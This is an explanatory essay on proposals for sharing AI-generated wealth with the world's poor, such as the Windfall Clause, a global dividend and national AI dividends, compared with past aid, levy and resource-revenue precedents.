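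### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its future profits if they become enormous. The rate rises with profit, as in an income tax, but the brackets are defined as shares of world output, so ordinary growth and inflation do not push a company into a higher one. The table applies the paper's illustrative schedule to a world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly today's level.

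| Company's yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that it gives away | Total payment at the top of the bracket | Payment as a share of all its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |
| Above 10% | 50% | – | – |

At a profit of exactly 1 percent of world output, the company pays:

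1% × (1% − 0.1%) × $120 trillion = $10.8 billion

The company has made $1.2 trillion and gives away less than 1 percent of it. Divided among 800 million people, that comes to less than 4 cents per person per day. A single company would have to make about $2.6 trillion, or 2.2 percent of world output, to fund $1 per person per day.

O'Keefe and colleagues keep payments small on profits below 1 percent of world output so that a company can show it means to honor the contract, and test how it works, before it owes large sums. In their example, a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060 would owe $488 billion that year, assuming world output of $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars).

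The schedule applies to each company separately, and several companies now sell leading AI systems. If one company made $5 trillion today, it would owe $771 billion, but five companies making $1 trillion each would owe only $44 billion in total.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to give away so much need not breach the directors' duty to their company, because American courts judge such decisions by what the directors could expect when they made them. They suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. After discounting for the delay and the low probability, they estimate that the promise would cost about $650 million, 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The argument weakens as AI companies become more successful, since at a 20 percent chance of those earnings the same promise would cost about $13 billion.

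### Whether a company would pay

Yelizarova warns in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits to avoid paying. For example, a company heading for a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $71 billion, but spending another $400 billion on research would reduce its profit to $1.1 trillion and its payment to $9.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues share this worry and think careful drafting and monitoring would close some loopholes, but they concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks its promise.

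The charity due to distribute the money would be a party to the contract, so it could sue. But a court might order the company to pay damages rather than keep its promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, suggests that the company promise a special class of shares instead of cash. A court is more likely to make the company hand over these shares, because the charity could not buy them elsewhere.

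Companies might also have reasons to keep their promise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies competing to develop transformative AI and finds that they rarely want to withdraw from the clause, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

OpenAI's history is less encouraging. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it. It dropped the cap when it reorganized in October 2025, before it had any such profits, and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. A contract with an independent charity would be harder to change, though the two sides could still renegotiate it.

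Another objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, and suggest that the clause could ask less of companies that already pay heavy taxes. But they point out that a company can sign without waiting for a political majority, and that money paid under the clause could go abroad, whereas governments spend taxes mainly on their own citizens.

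The clause does not guarantee that the money would reach poor countries. In a longer report, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) sketch three ways to distribute it and invite other ideas. They mention both people who lose their jobs to AI and poor countries that lose the chance to industrialize, and these groups could compete for the same money.

### A global dividend

Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes a fund that would make regular payments to everyone in the world, starting with the poorest communities. Even a small fund would be useful if it started there. The $10.8 billion from the Windfall Clause would pay $1 a day to about 30 million people, more than the population of Malawi.

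She argues that people have a right to these payments because AI companies built their models on shared infrastructure, public data and centuries of human knowledge. This right would have little force unless a court recognized it. Alaska pays its residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut the payments when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members from casino revenue, protects their payments under tribal law. A global fund would have no legislature or courts of its own, so it would probably depend on the laws of the country where it kept its money.

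Yelizarova considers three main ways to pay for the dividend: company shares, fees from businesses that use AI, and taxes.

If the fund held shares, its income would not depend on profits being concentrated in one company. If AI companies together made $5 trillion a year in profit, a 5 percent stake in all of them would bring in $250 billion a year, assuming they paid no corporate tax and distributed all their profit. But the fund would have to get the shares before they became too expensive, and guess which companies would earn the profits. These might be AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers or ordinary businesses that replace their staff with AI.

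Large businesses that replace many workers would pay the fees, and AI companies would make payment a condition of using their best models. However, an AI company that refused to charge the fee could win its rivals' customers, so all the AI companies would have to act together, which competition law might forbid.

Governments could also contribute part of their AI tax revenue. The Windfall Trust's plan for a higher global minimum tax would raise an estimated $400 billion a year, mostly for fairly rich governments. If they gave a tenth of it to 800 million people, each person would get about 14 cents a day.

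Yelizarova thinks governments might agree to share more wealth in a crisis, if AI destroyed so many jobs that people could no longer afford what businesses produced. But such a crisis would give the American government a much stronger reason to pay American consumers than Malawian ones.

The idea is still at the planning stage. In July 2026, the Windfall Trust helped bring together 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations to plan for two very different AI futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

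### Sharing in return for cooperation

Countries that lead in AI may share more willingly if they get something in return. Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for benefit sharing: growth in poorer countries, those countries' wish to control their own technology, and the strategic interests of the leading states. The United States, for example, could offer money or supervised access to its best AI systems to countries that follow safety rules or help enforce export controls.

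*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by an AI governance group at Oxford, also links benefits to safety, but its aim is a fairer distribution. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. It also covers what poorer countries need before they can benefit.

Low-income states have little to offer in a strategic deal. The United States would probably pay most for the cooperation of countries that could build dangerous AI or that make essential parts for it, such as China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Malawi, for example, has no advanced AI program that it could agree to halt. Some low-income states do have something to offer, as the Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals and most have a vote at the UN.

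A strategic deal also depends on trust. If AI made one country so powerful that no other could punish it, that country could stop paying once it had what it wanted.

Countries that share AI can also use it to coerce recipients. If a country runs its hospitals on an American AI system, the United States could threaten to cut off access unless the country supports it in a trade dispute. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare benefit sharing to foreign aid as a tool of rivalry between the United States and China, and expect sharing to concentrate power further in those two countries.

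Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that the pressure may look like an advantage to the country applying it. They recommend giving poorer countries a say in AI governance and starting with low-risk help such as basic digital infrastructure. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries with enough bargaining power to demand better terms, such as India, OpenAI's second-largest market. But India's interests may differ from those of much poorer states.

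A donor has somewhat less control when it gives money than when it gives access to AI, because a family can spend cash it has already received even if relations worsen. The donor can still withhold the next payment. One country would find it harder to exert this control through a fund with many donors. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global fund for AI, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026).

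### Dividends for Americans

Many of the recent political proposals would share AI wealth only within the United States:

- OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. DevStyleR reports that OpenAI's April 2026 paper warns that the gains could otherwise go to a small number of companies, including OpenAI itself.
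- Alex Bores, a congressional candidate, proposed payments that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", as Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports. A token tax, shares in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code would fund them.
- Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a levy on AI companies' stock, also for the benefit of Americans.
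- James Talarico, a Senate nominee in Texas, campaigned on a plan to give every American citizen a piece of the AI companies.

*Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) quotes Talarico's argument that the public deserves "royalty checks" because AI companies use "our collective intellectual property". But AI models are trained on text and images from all over the world, and Yelizarova makes much the same argument for paying everyone.

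A national fund could move money from poor countries to a rich one. If an American fund owned 5 percent of an AI company, Americans would own 5 percent of the profit from its subscribers in Malawi. A reader commenting on *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* warns that if international treaties also kept advanced AI from spreading to other countries, most of humanity would get neither the technology nor the money.

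### Payments to foreigners in AI 2040

One recent American plan would share AI wealth with foreigners. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The plan describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to build AI smarter than humans. *AI 2040* recommends the scenario's main policies and presents their effects as predictions.

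In the scenario, the American government charges for permits to use computing power and robots, and distributes most of the revenue to American adults. It also pays about four billion adults in other countries, excluding China, which has its own AI boom. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives these amounts:

| Yearly payment per adult | United States | Other countries, excluding China | American payment as a multiple |
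|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $45,000 | $1,200 | 37.5 |
| By 2035 | $1 million | $10,000 | 100 |

The first foreign payments would cost $4.8 trillion a year, 16 times as much as paying $1 a day to 800 million people. The average payment of $1,200 is more than the $1,135 income ceiling for the low-income group. But payments to Americans would grow faster than foreign payments, so the foreign share of the total would fall from 28 percent to 13 percent by 2035, assuming about 270 million American adults.

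According to a reader's comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the only reason the plan's appendix gives for paying foreigners less is plausibility. The concern was apparently that readers would not believe an American government would pay everyone equally.

The amounts also depend on extraordinary economic growth. A reader comment under the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s.

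A more modest payment would need much less growth. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become before income from it could fund a basic income costing 11 percent of American GDP. If the government captures about 15 percent of the income from AI, then AI has to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it takes over. If the government captures a third, 3.2 times is enough. At the lower rate of capture, the requirement for a larger or smaller payment is:

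required productivity = 5.6 × (payment as a share of GDP ÷ 11%)^0.66

Adding payments to foreigners worth 1 percent of GDP raises the requirement only from 5.6 to 5.9. In the United States, 1 percent of GDP is a little over $300 billion, enough to pay 800 million people $1 a day. If AI ever lets the United States pay its own citizens a basic income, the country could probably afford to help the world's poorest people too.

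A rich country that agreed to share its AI wealth might not keep paying. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* notes that rich countries already make large payments to people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. But most of these people are citizens who can vote, unlike foreigners. Foreign aid is a closer comparison, and grants to poor countries have already fallen sharply.

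### What AI companies have promised

Some AI companies and their foundations already give money away. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation pledged $50 million in funding, technology and technical help for clinics in African countries, starting with Rwanda, a low-income state. They aim to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, or about $50,000 per clinic.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that gave up its claim to profits above the cap, made a much larger commitment in October 2025, when it held about 26 percent of OpenAI. It promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI, but did not reserve a share for poor countries. The $25 billion would pay 800 million people $1 each a day for about a month. The foundation's shares are the closest existing equivalent to the stake a global dividend fund would need, but its board decides how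 to spend the money.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That could become a very large sum, but they have not promised it to any particular country. Google's philanthropic arm added $15 million to a fund for think tanks and universities that study AI (Johnson 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). That money pays for research rather than transfers to households.

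These gifts can arrive sooner than a windfall payment because they do not depend on record profits. But people in poor countries generally have no legal claim to them, so a donor that changes its priorities can spend the money elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who must pay | What triggers payment | Who can enforce it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | A company's profit exceeds 0.1% of world output | The charity named in the contract, through the courts | Not settled |
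| Global dividend funded by shares | Companies in which the fund owns shares | The companies pay dividends | The fund, as a shareholder | Everyone, starting with the poorest |
| Strategic sharing | Countries that lead in AI | The other country cooperates | Each side, by withdrawing its part | Mostly countries with something to offer |
| *AI 2040* | The American government | It sells permits for computing power and robots | American voters and courts, if Congress makes it law | American adults, with smaller payments abroad |
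| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Depends on the law | The fund's investments make money | American voters and courts | Americans |
| Corporate gifts | The donor, if it keeps its pledge | The donor decides to give | Usually nobody in the receiving country | Whoever the donor chooses |

An American law would probably be the easiest of these proposals to enforce, but American voters, who could defend it, would gain little from payments abroad. The global dividend proposal chooses its recipients most fairly, but it requires someone to donate the shares.

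### Spreading ownership earlier

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the Windfall Clause takes effect only after one company has become extremely powerful. The US government broke up the Bell System, the dominant American telephone company, whose revenue in the 1970s was less than 0.4 percent of world output. A company with *profits* of 1 percent of world output would be far larger. Governments might break it up or nationalize it before it owed much under the clause, or it might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

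A company that earns a tenth of world output would pay 1.81 percent of world output, or 18 percent of its profits, not about 1.81 percent of its profits as stated in the article. It would keep the other 82 percent, so the objection about its power still applies.

The Collective Intelligence Project recommends "predistribution", or giving more people a share in AI's benefits from the start. Its suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, support for more languages, and internet access for the more than one billion people who lack it. O'Keefe and colleagues could accept all of this, since they present the clause as one possible tool among many and also support public solutions. The Collective Intelligence Project says redistribution may still be necessary.

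These measures can start helping a low-income state before anyone earns a windfall. An AI system that works well in Chichewa could help a Malawian farmer this year. But better access gives her no claim on the profits of the company that built the system. Her government may collect only about $150 per person in taxes, so it has little to spend on the company's shares.

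## How earlier promises to share wealth between countries turned out

No AI company has yet had to pay under a Windfall Clause, so nobody knows whether one would pay. But rich countries and profitable companies have been promising to share wealth with poorer countries for more than fifty years, and some of those promises closely resemble the AI proposals.

### The 0.7 percent aid target

In 1970, the UN General Assembly asked each rich country to give at least 0.7 percent of its national income in aid by the middle of the decade. The resolution called for "best efforts" and was not binding, and the United States never accepted the target.

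In 2025, the OECD's main group of donors gave $174.3 billion in aid, or 0.26 percent of their combined income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Reaching the 0.7 percent target would have taken about $469 billion. The $295 billion shortfall is slightly more than it would cost to pay 800 million people $1 a day for a year. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target.

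Britain wrote the target into law in 2015, but if the government misses it, the law only requires a minister to explain why to parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5 percent of national income in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027.

Much of the money donors count as aid never reaches a poor country. In 2025, they spent $23 billion of it on refugees at home. That is nearly as much as the $23.5 billion they gave directly to the least developed countries, a UN category that includes most low-income states.

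By the OECD's count, aid was $215.1 billion in 2024. It fell by 23.1 percent in 2025 after adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three-quarters of the fall. In *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), the OECD expects another drop of 6.9 percent in 2026. It describes the cuts as policy choices, since aid would be 4.4 percent higher in 2028 than in 2025 if donors kept giving the same share of their income. The OECD instead expects it to be 9.9 percent lower. Malawi, which gets about 60 percent of its health spending from abroad, could lose half of its direct health aid from these donors between 2024 and 2026.

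Environmental promises have a similar record. In 2009, rich countries said they would provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They reached that amount in 2022, largely through loans. They also missed a target of $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that new public pledges of climate finance fell by more than 70 percent in 2026.

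### A voluntary levy on companies

The closest precedent for a voluntary AI levy is the Cali Fund, which almost every country agreed to in 2024. Governments created it so that companies would pay for using genetic data from public databases, much as advocates of a global AI dividend want AI companies to pay for using the world's text and images. A scientist who collects a plant in Colombia usually needs permission and may have to share any profits, but a drug company that downloads the plant's genetic sequence faces few such rules.

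The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2024 agreement, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, covers companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Covered companies that benefit from genetic sequence data "should" pay 1 percent of their profit or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The agreement's list of industries includes AI services related to the data.

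The drug company AstraZeneca made a pre-tax profit of $8.7 billion on revenue of $54 billion in 2024, so it would owe $87 million at 1% of profit or $54 million at 0.1% of revenue. Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, reports that British officials invited AstraZeneca to be among the first contributors and that it did not take up the offer.

A study for the convention estimated that the Cali Fund could raise $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Makowska-Curran, in a paper for the London School of Economics, estimated about $0.9 billion under "realistic voluntary uptake". The British government called the first donation, of $1,000, a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. By October 2026, 20 months after it opened, the fund had received $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026)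 lists three small contributors: Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000.

Companies have little reason to pay. Negotiators considered writing that companies "shall" or "will" pay but settled on "should", and the agreement only invites governments to encourage payment. An adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country has, or is discussing, a law to encourage it. A company that pays therefore bears a cost that its competitors avoid, and it can't be sure that a certificate from the fund will protect it from being charged again under national law.

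In its submission to the convention, the drug industry's international trade group called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose how much to give (Sherrington and Healy, 2026, *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature*). Payment is already voluntary, so a company that objected only to the rate could have paid part of it, but the big drug companies have paid nothing.

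Compulsory contributions would probably raise far more money than voluntary ones. British companies have voluntarily given $6,000, while consultants working for the British government estimated that a mandatory 1 percent levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on genetic data would raise about $85 million.

In October 2026, the president of the UN biodiversity talks proposed keeping the rates and leaving the unresolved questions for the next summit, in 2028. Under that draft decision, the fund could make payments before then only if it reached $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the present pace.

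No one can force AI companies to sign the Windfall Clause, but it might work better than the Cali Fund for two reasons. It is a binding contract once a company signs, and it commits the company to share money it has not yet earned. Drug companies paying into the Cali Fund would have to give up part of their current profit.

### The seabed treaty

Countries have agreed before to share a fortune that no one had yet made. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that an international agency control mining on the deep seabed. He predicted that by 1975 the agency could have $5 billion a year for poor countries. In 1970, the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind", and a 1982 treaty made sharing the proceeds from mining it a legal duty.

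By the end of 2025, companies had explored the international seabed but nobody had begun commercial mining there, so there was no mining revenue to share. The International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, was still negotiating what miners would pay. The lack of revenue is mostly because mining several kilometers down turned out to be much harder and less profitable than Pardo expected, rather than because countries broke their promise.

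However, the countries likely to pay weakened the deal before there were any profits to share. The United States refused to sign the 1982 treaty, and other industrial countries also disliked its mining rules. A 1994 agreement dropped the fixed schedule of payments and the requirement that mining companies hand over technology to the authority and poor countries. The United States still did not join. In April 2025, as demand for battery metals made mining look more attractive, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for international waters under American law. A company that mined under such a permit would operate outside the treaty's system for sharing revenue.

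An early promise may therefore be easier to obtain, as the Windfall Clause assumes, but the payers have many years to change it.

### COVAX

Governments can also promise to share a product, such as the computing power or access to models in some of the AI proposals. The World Health Organization and two partners set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the world and distribute them in proportion to population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

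COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022. By then, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Rich governments had given COVAX money and, later, doses, but its rules let them sign their own contracts with manufacturers. They had bought most of the early supply before COVAX had enough cash to compete. India then halted exports from COVAX's main supplier during its own outbreak.

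COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after it was meant to reach that total. The delay mattered a great deal in a pandemic. A delay might matter less for cash payments, but a country short of advanced chips would probably also meet its own needs first.

### Three promises that payers kept

In July 2006, France began adding a charge to airline tickets, from €1 for an economy seat within Europe to €40 for a long business-class flight. Most of the money went to Unitaid, an agency that helps poor countries get cheaper drugs and tests for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. France expected about €200 million a year and collected close to that. Passengers pay when they buy a ticket and airlines pass the money on, so the funding doesn't depend on a new decision to give each year.

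The same year, several European governments began backing bonds for Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. The governments sign legally binding pledges to pay fixed sums over as long as 20 years or more. A finance company sells bonds on the strength of those pledges, gives the proceeds to Gavi and repays investors as the governments pay. For example, a pledge of $10 million a year for 20 years is worth about $136 million today at an interest rate of 4 percent:

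$10 million × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.04 = $136 million

Gavi can spend the $136 million on vaccines at once. The bonds do not create new money, since the governments eventually pay $200 million. But a later government that wants to cut aid still owes what its predecessor pledged. The original plan was to raise $4 billion in ten years, and the bonds raised about $5 billion.

The American HIV program PEPFAR began in 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years. Congress provided almost $19 billion. By 2024, the program was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people, and the US government credited it with saving about 25 million lives.

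PEPFAR lacked the legal protection of the Gavi bonds because Congress voted on its budget every year. It survived three changes of president, and Congress rejected deep cuts during Trump's first term. In January 2025, his second administration froze foreign aid, which interrupted HIV services in many countries even after officials allowed some treatment to resume. The OECD estimates that aid for population and reproductive health, which includes HIV programs, could fall by up to 54.1 percent between 2024 and 2026.

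### Why some promises held

| Promise | Legal form | Expected | Delivered | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of income in aid | UN resolution | $469 billion in 2025 | $174.3 billion | Governments can cut aid without penalty |
| Cali Fund | Voluntary | $1–10 billion a year | $7,085 in 20 months | Companies gain little by paying before their rivals |
| Seabed mining | Treaty, without the United States | $5 billion a year by 1975 | No mining revenue by the end of 2025 | Mining did not become profitable |
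| COVAX | Contracts and voluntary donations | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | Just under half by then | Rich countries bought first |
| French ticket levy | National tax | About €200 million a year | Close to that | Airlines collect it with each ticket |
| Gavi bonds | Binding pledges | $4 billion in ten years | About $5 billion | Governments owe the money |
| PEPFAR | US law and yearly budgets | $15 billion in five years | Almost $19 billion | Support from both parties, until the 2025 cuts |

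Automatic or binding payment seems to matter most. The ticket levy and the bonds removed the yearly decision to pay, while PEPFAR suffered badly once an administration decided against it. But governments can redirect even a tax. France sharply increased its ticket levy in 2025 to raise money for its own budget.

A narrow purpose also helps. The Gavi bonds began as a pilot for a plan by Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, to raise an extra $50 billion a year for development in general. Governments never adopted that much larger plan, although it would have used the same kind of bond. PEPFAR could tell Congress how many people were alive because of its drugs, while it is hard to say what another tenth of a percent of national income in general aid would achieve.

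Donors also give more readily when they have something at stake. PEPFAR's supporters included evangelical Christians and officials who saw AIDS as a threat to American security. In 2025, amid the record cuts, the same donors and the European Union's institutions increased aid to Ukraine by 18.7 percent to $44.9 billion, much of it in loans. They provided $28.1 billion to all the least developed countries combined. Self-interest can also work against sharing, as it did when governments supporting COVAX put their own citizens first.

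With only seven cases, the pattern could be partly luck. The successful programs were also small and concerned with health. Even PEPFAR cost only about $6.5 billion in 2024, while giving 800 million people $1 a day would cost about 45 times as much per year. A small tax on AI subscriptions in rich countries that paid for malaria drugs would resemble the ticket levy. A global dividend would be closer to the aid target in size and breadth, so it would need much stronger legal protection than that target had.

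### Whether richer donors give more

None of these payers became several times richer within a decade, as some countries might with transformative AI. Growth that fast would make the same transfer a much smaller share of the payer's income. Paying $1 a day to 800 million people would take 0.44 percent of the OECD donors' present income of about $67 trillion, but 0.044 percent if that income grew tenfold.

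Donor countries did not give a larger share of their income as they grew richer. In 1960, they gave about 0.5 percent of their income as aid. Their income per person has more than tripled since then, and the share has fallen by about half. It dropped to around 0.22 percent in the late 1990s, when their economies were growing well but the end of the Cold War had removed a strategic reason for using aid to win allies.

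Recent aid levels have not followed donors' economic growth either. In 2020, the donors' combined GDP fell by 4.1 percent, but they increased aid by 4 percent. From 2019 to 2025, their GDP grew by about 11 percent while aid fell by 4.2 percent.

The best counterexample is the Gulf oil boom, which suggests that a sudden windfall can make governments more generous. After oil prices soared in 1973, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates became some of the world's most generous donors, giving an average of 1.5 percent of their income between 1973 and 2008. But much of the money went to other Arab states, where the donors had political and religious ties, and the share of income they gave fell considerably after the first years.

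Aid can rise even when donors give a smaller share of their income, if that income grows fast enough. If donors' income tripled and they halved the share they gave, aid would still rise by 50 percent. The United States gave just under 0.1 percent of its income in aid in 2025. If its income grew tenfold and it kept giving 0.1 percent, it would give about $300 billion a year, enough to pay 800 million people $1 a day if all of it went to them. Only about 13 percent of OECD donors' aid now goes directly to the least developed countries.

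Donor governments could also feel short of money while their economies boomed, if AI cut their wage tax revenue just as unemployed citizens needed more help.

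## What happens when large sums reach a weak state

If a low-income state received large sums from AI, as tax or as a transfer from abroad, the money would come from distant companies or governments and create few local jobs. Offshore oil revenue arrives in much the same way, so looking at who has benefited from it gives some idea of who would benefit from AI revenue.

### Oil money in Brazilian towns

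Brazilian law gives coastal towns a share of the royalties from oilfields off their shores. The rigs are many miles out and their operators buy almost nothing from these towns, so the oil affects the towns mainly through their governments' budgets. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compare 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. In 1970, before companies had found most of the oil, the two groups were similar after adjustment for geography.

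By 2000, governments with oil had more revenue and reported spending more in every major area. Census data and official records show few results.

| Area of spending | Reported increase per extra real of oil revenue | What residents got |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban services | 18 cents | Possibly better garbage collection, but no better housing |
| Education | 14 cents | Perhaps 3 teachers and 2 classrooms per million reais, five years later |
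| Transport | 13 cents | No additional paved roads |
| Health | 10 cents | No clear increase in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 cents | No clear increase in benefits received |

For each extra real of revenue per person, incomes in the poorest fifth of households rose by about 10 cents. They would have risen by a full real if the towns had divided the money equally. These towns had been receiving oil money for years, and a town can hire teachers or send out benefits quickly, even if slow construction might explain some missing roads.

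Caselli and Michaels suspect that mayors used much of the money to enrich themselves and buy votes. In 2008, senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, were accused of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. This evidence is circumstantial. The main estimates also depend heavily on the two areas with the most oil per person, although the conclusions hold in a larger sample that includes onshore producers.

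### Why outside money can weaken accountability

In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a government that relies on income from abroad, such as oil payments. Such a government has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can spend the money on police or on jobs for its supporters.

Citizens may also not know how much money their government receives. In a 2004 survey in Campos, 66 percent of respondents underestimated the town's monthly oil revenue, which was between 20 million and 50 million reais. If residents think the town receives 15 million when it receives 35 million, a mayor can provide 15 million reais' worth of services, steal the rest and still seem honest.

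People may fail to act against the misuse of public money more because they lack information than because they lack interest. Experiments in Ghana and Uganda, published in 2019, found that people were about as willing to act against the misuse of oil or aid money as against the misuse of taxes. In Uganda in the early 1990s, primary schools received only about 13 percent of a grant that the central government sent them through local officials. The government then began publishing the amounts in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were receiving more than 80 percent. Other reforms took place over the same period, so publishing the amounts probably explains only part of the increase.

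### Chad's spending rules

Chad shows how hard it is for outsiders to control the spending. In 2000, the World Bank agreed to support oilfields in southern Chad and a pipeline through Cameroon to the sea. In return, a Chadian law set aside 10 percent of royalties and dividends for future generations and 5 percent of royalties for the oil region. About 85 percent of the rest had to go to priorities such as health and education. Oil companies paid into an account in London, and a committee that included civil society groups reviewed the spending plans.

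The oil began to flow in 2003, earlier than expected, and prices rose sharply. In December 2005, the government abolished the fund for future generations and changed other parts of the law. The Bank froze the London account, then released the money in 2006 after Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority areas. Chad missed that target by a wide margin. In 2008 it repaid $65.7 million to the Bank, which then ended its role in the country's oil sector.

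Chad's government revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90 percent of it from oil. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), this was far more than all of the country's foreign aid, so donors lost most of their leverage. The government built roads at inflated prices and opened facilities that it could not supply. More people got clean water, but child mortality rose and corruption worsened. A renewed civil war makes it hard to say how much of this was due to oil.

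The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group still thinks that priority areas received more money than they would have without the agreement. It blames the failure mainly on the Chadian government's lack of commitment and doubts that different rules would have saved the program. A company or foreign government that attached conditions to AI money would face a similar problem. Threatening to withhold the next payment might work while the payments were small, but the Bank could not cut off Chad's income, which came from the country's own oil.

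### Botswana and the dispute over a resource curse

Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. It found large diamond deposits the following year, and income per person then grew by about 7 percent a year for three decades. The government had moved mineral rights from the tribes to the state, which reduced the risk of a fight over them. It negotiated a half share in the main mining company, saved some of the revenue and aimed to invest the rest, including in schools and clinics.

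Botswana already had fairly strong institutions when the diamond revenue arrived. Its chiefs traditionally consulted public assemblies, and its first governments kept experienced civil servants and held regular elections. Even so, it remains very unequal and depends heavily on diamonds. When sales slumped in the mid-2020s, it drew down its savings, and in August 2025 it declared a public health emergency over shortages of medicine.

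Economists disagree about whether there is a general "resource curse". Early studies found that countries with large resource exports relative to GDP grew more slowly. But that ratio may be high because war or bad government has ruined a country's other industries. In 2008, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte measured the resources in the ground instead and found no such harm. *Brazil’s Oil Boom and its Effects on Local Economies* cites a study in which oil raised education and income in American counties without hurting industry.

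The political evidence is also mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that a harmful effect appeared after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had controlled. Before then, much of the profit never reached the state.

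Resource money probably does the most damage where institutions are already weak, as they are in many low-income states. But a windfall in Rwanda might turn out very differently from one in Chad.

### Aid payments and offshore bank accounts

Foreign aid differs from oil revenue in that donors usually monitor how governments spend it. In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022) tested whether elites divert some of it anyway. They compared when the World Bank paid 22 highly aid-dependent countries between 1990 and 2010 with changes in those countries' foreign bank deposits.

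In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1 percent of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands grew by an extra 3.4 percent. Deposits in places such as Germany and France did not rise. Haven deposits averaged 2.2 percent of GDP, so the estimated leakage is:

leakage = (3.4% × 2.2% of GDP) ÷ 1% of GDP = 7.5%

In a country with a GDP of $10 billion, for example, residents would hold $220 million in havens. A $100 million aid payment would raise that amount by about $7.5 million.

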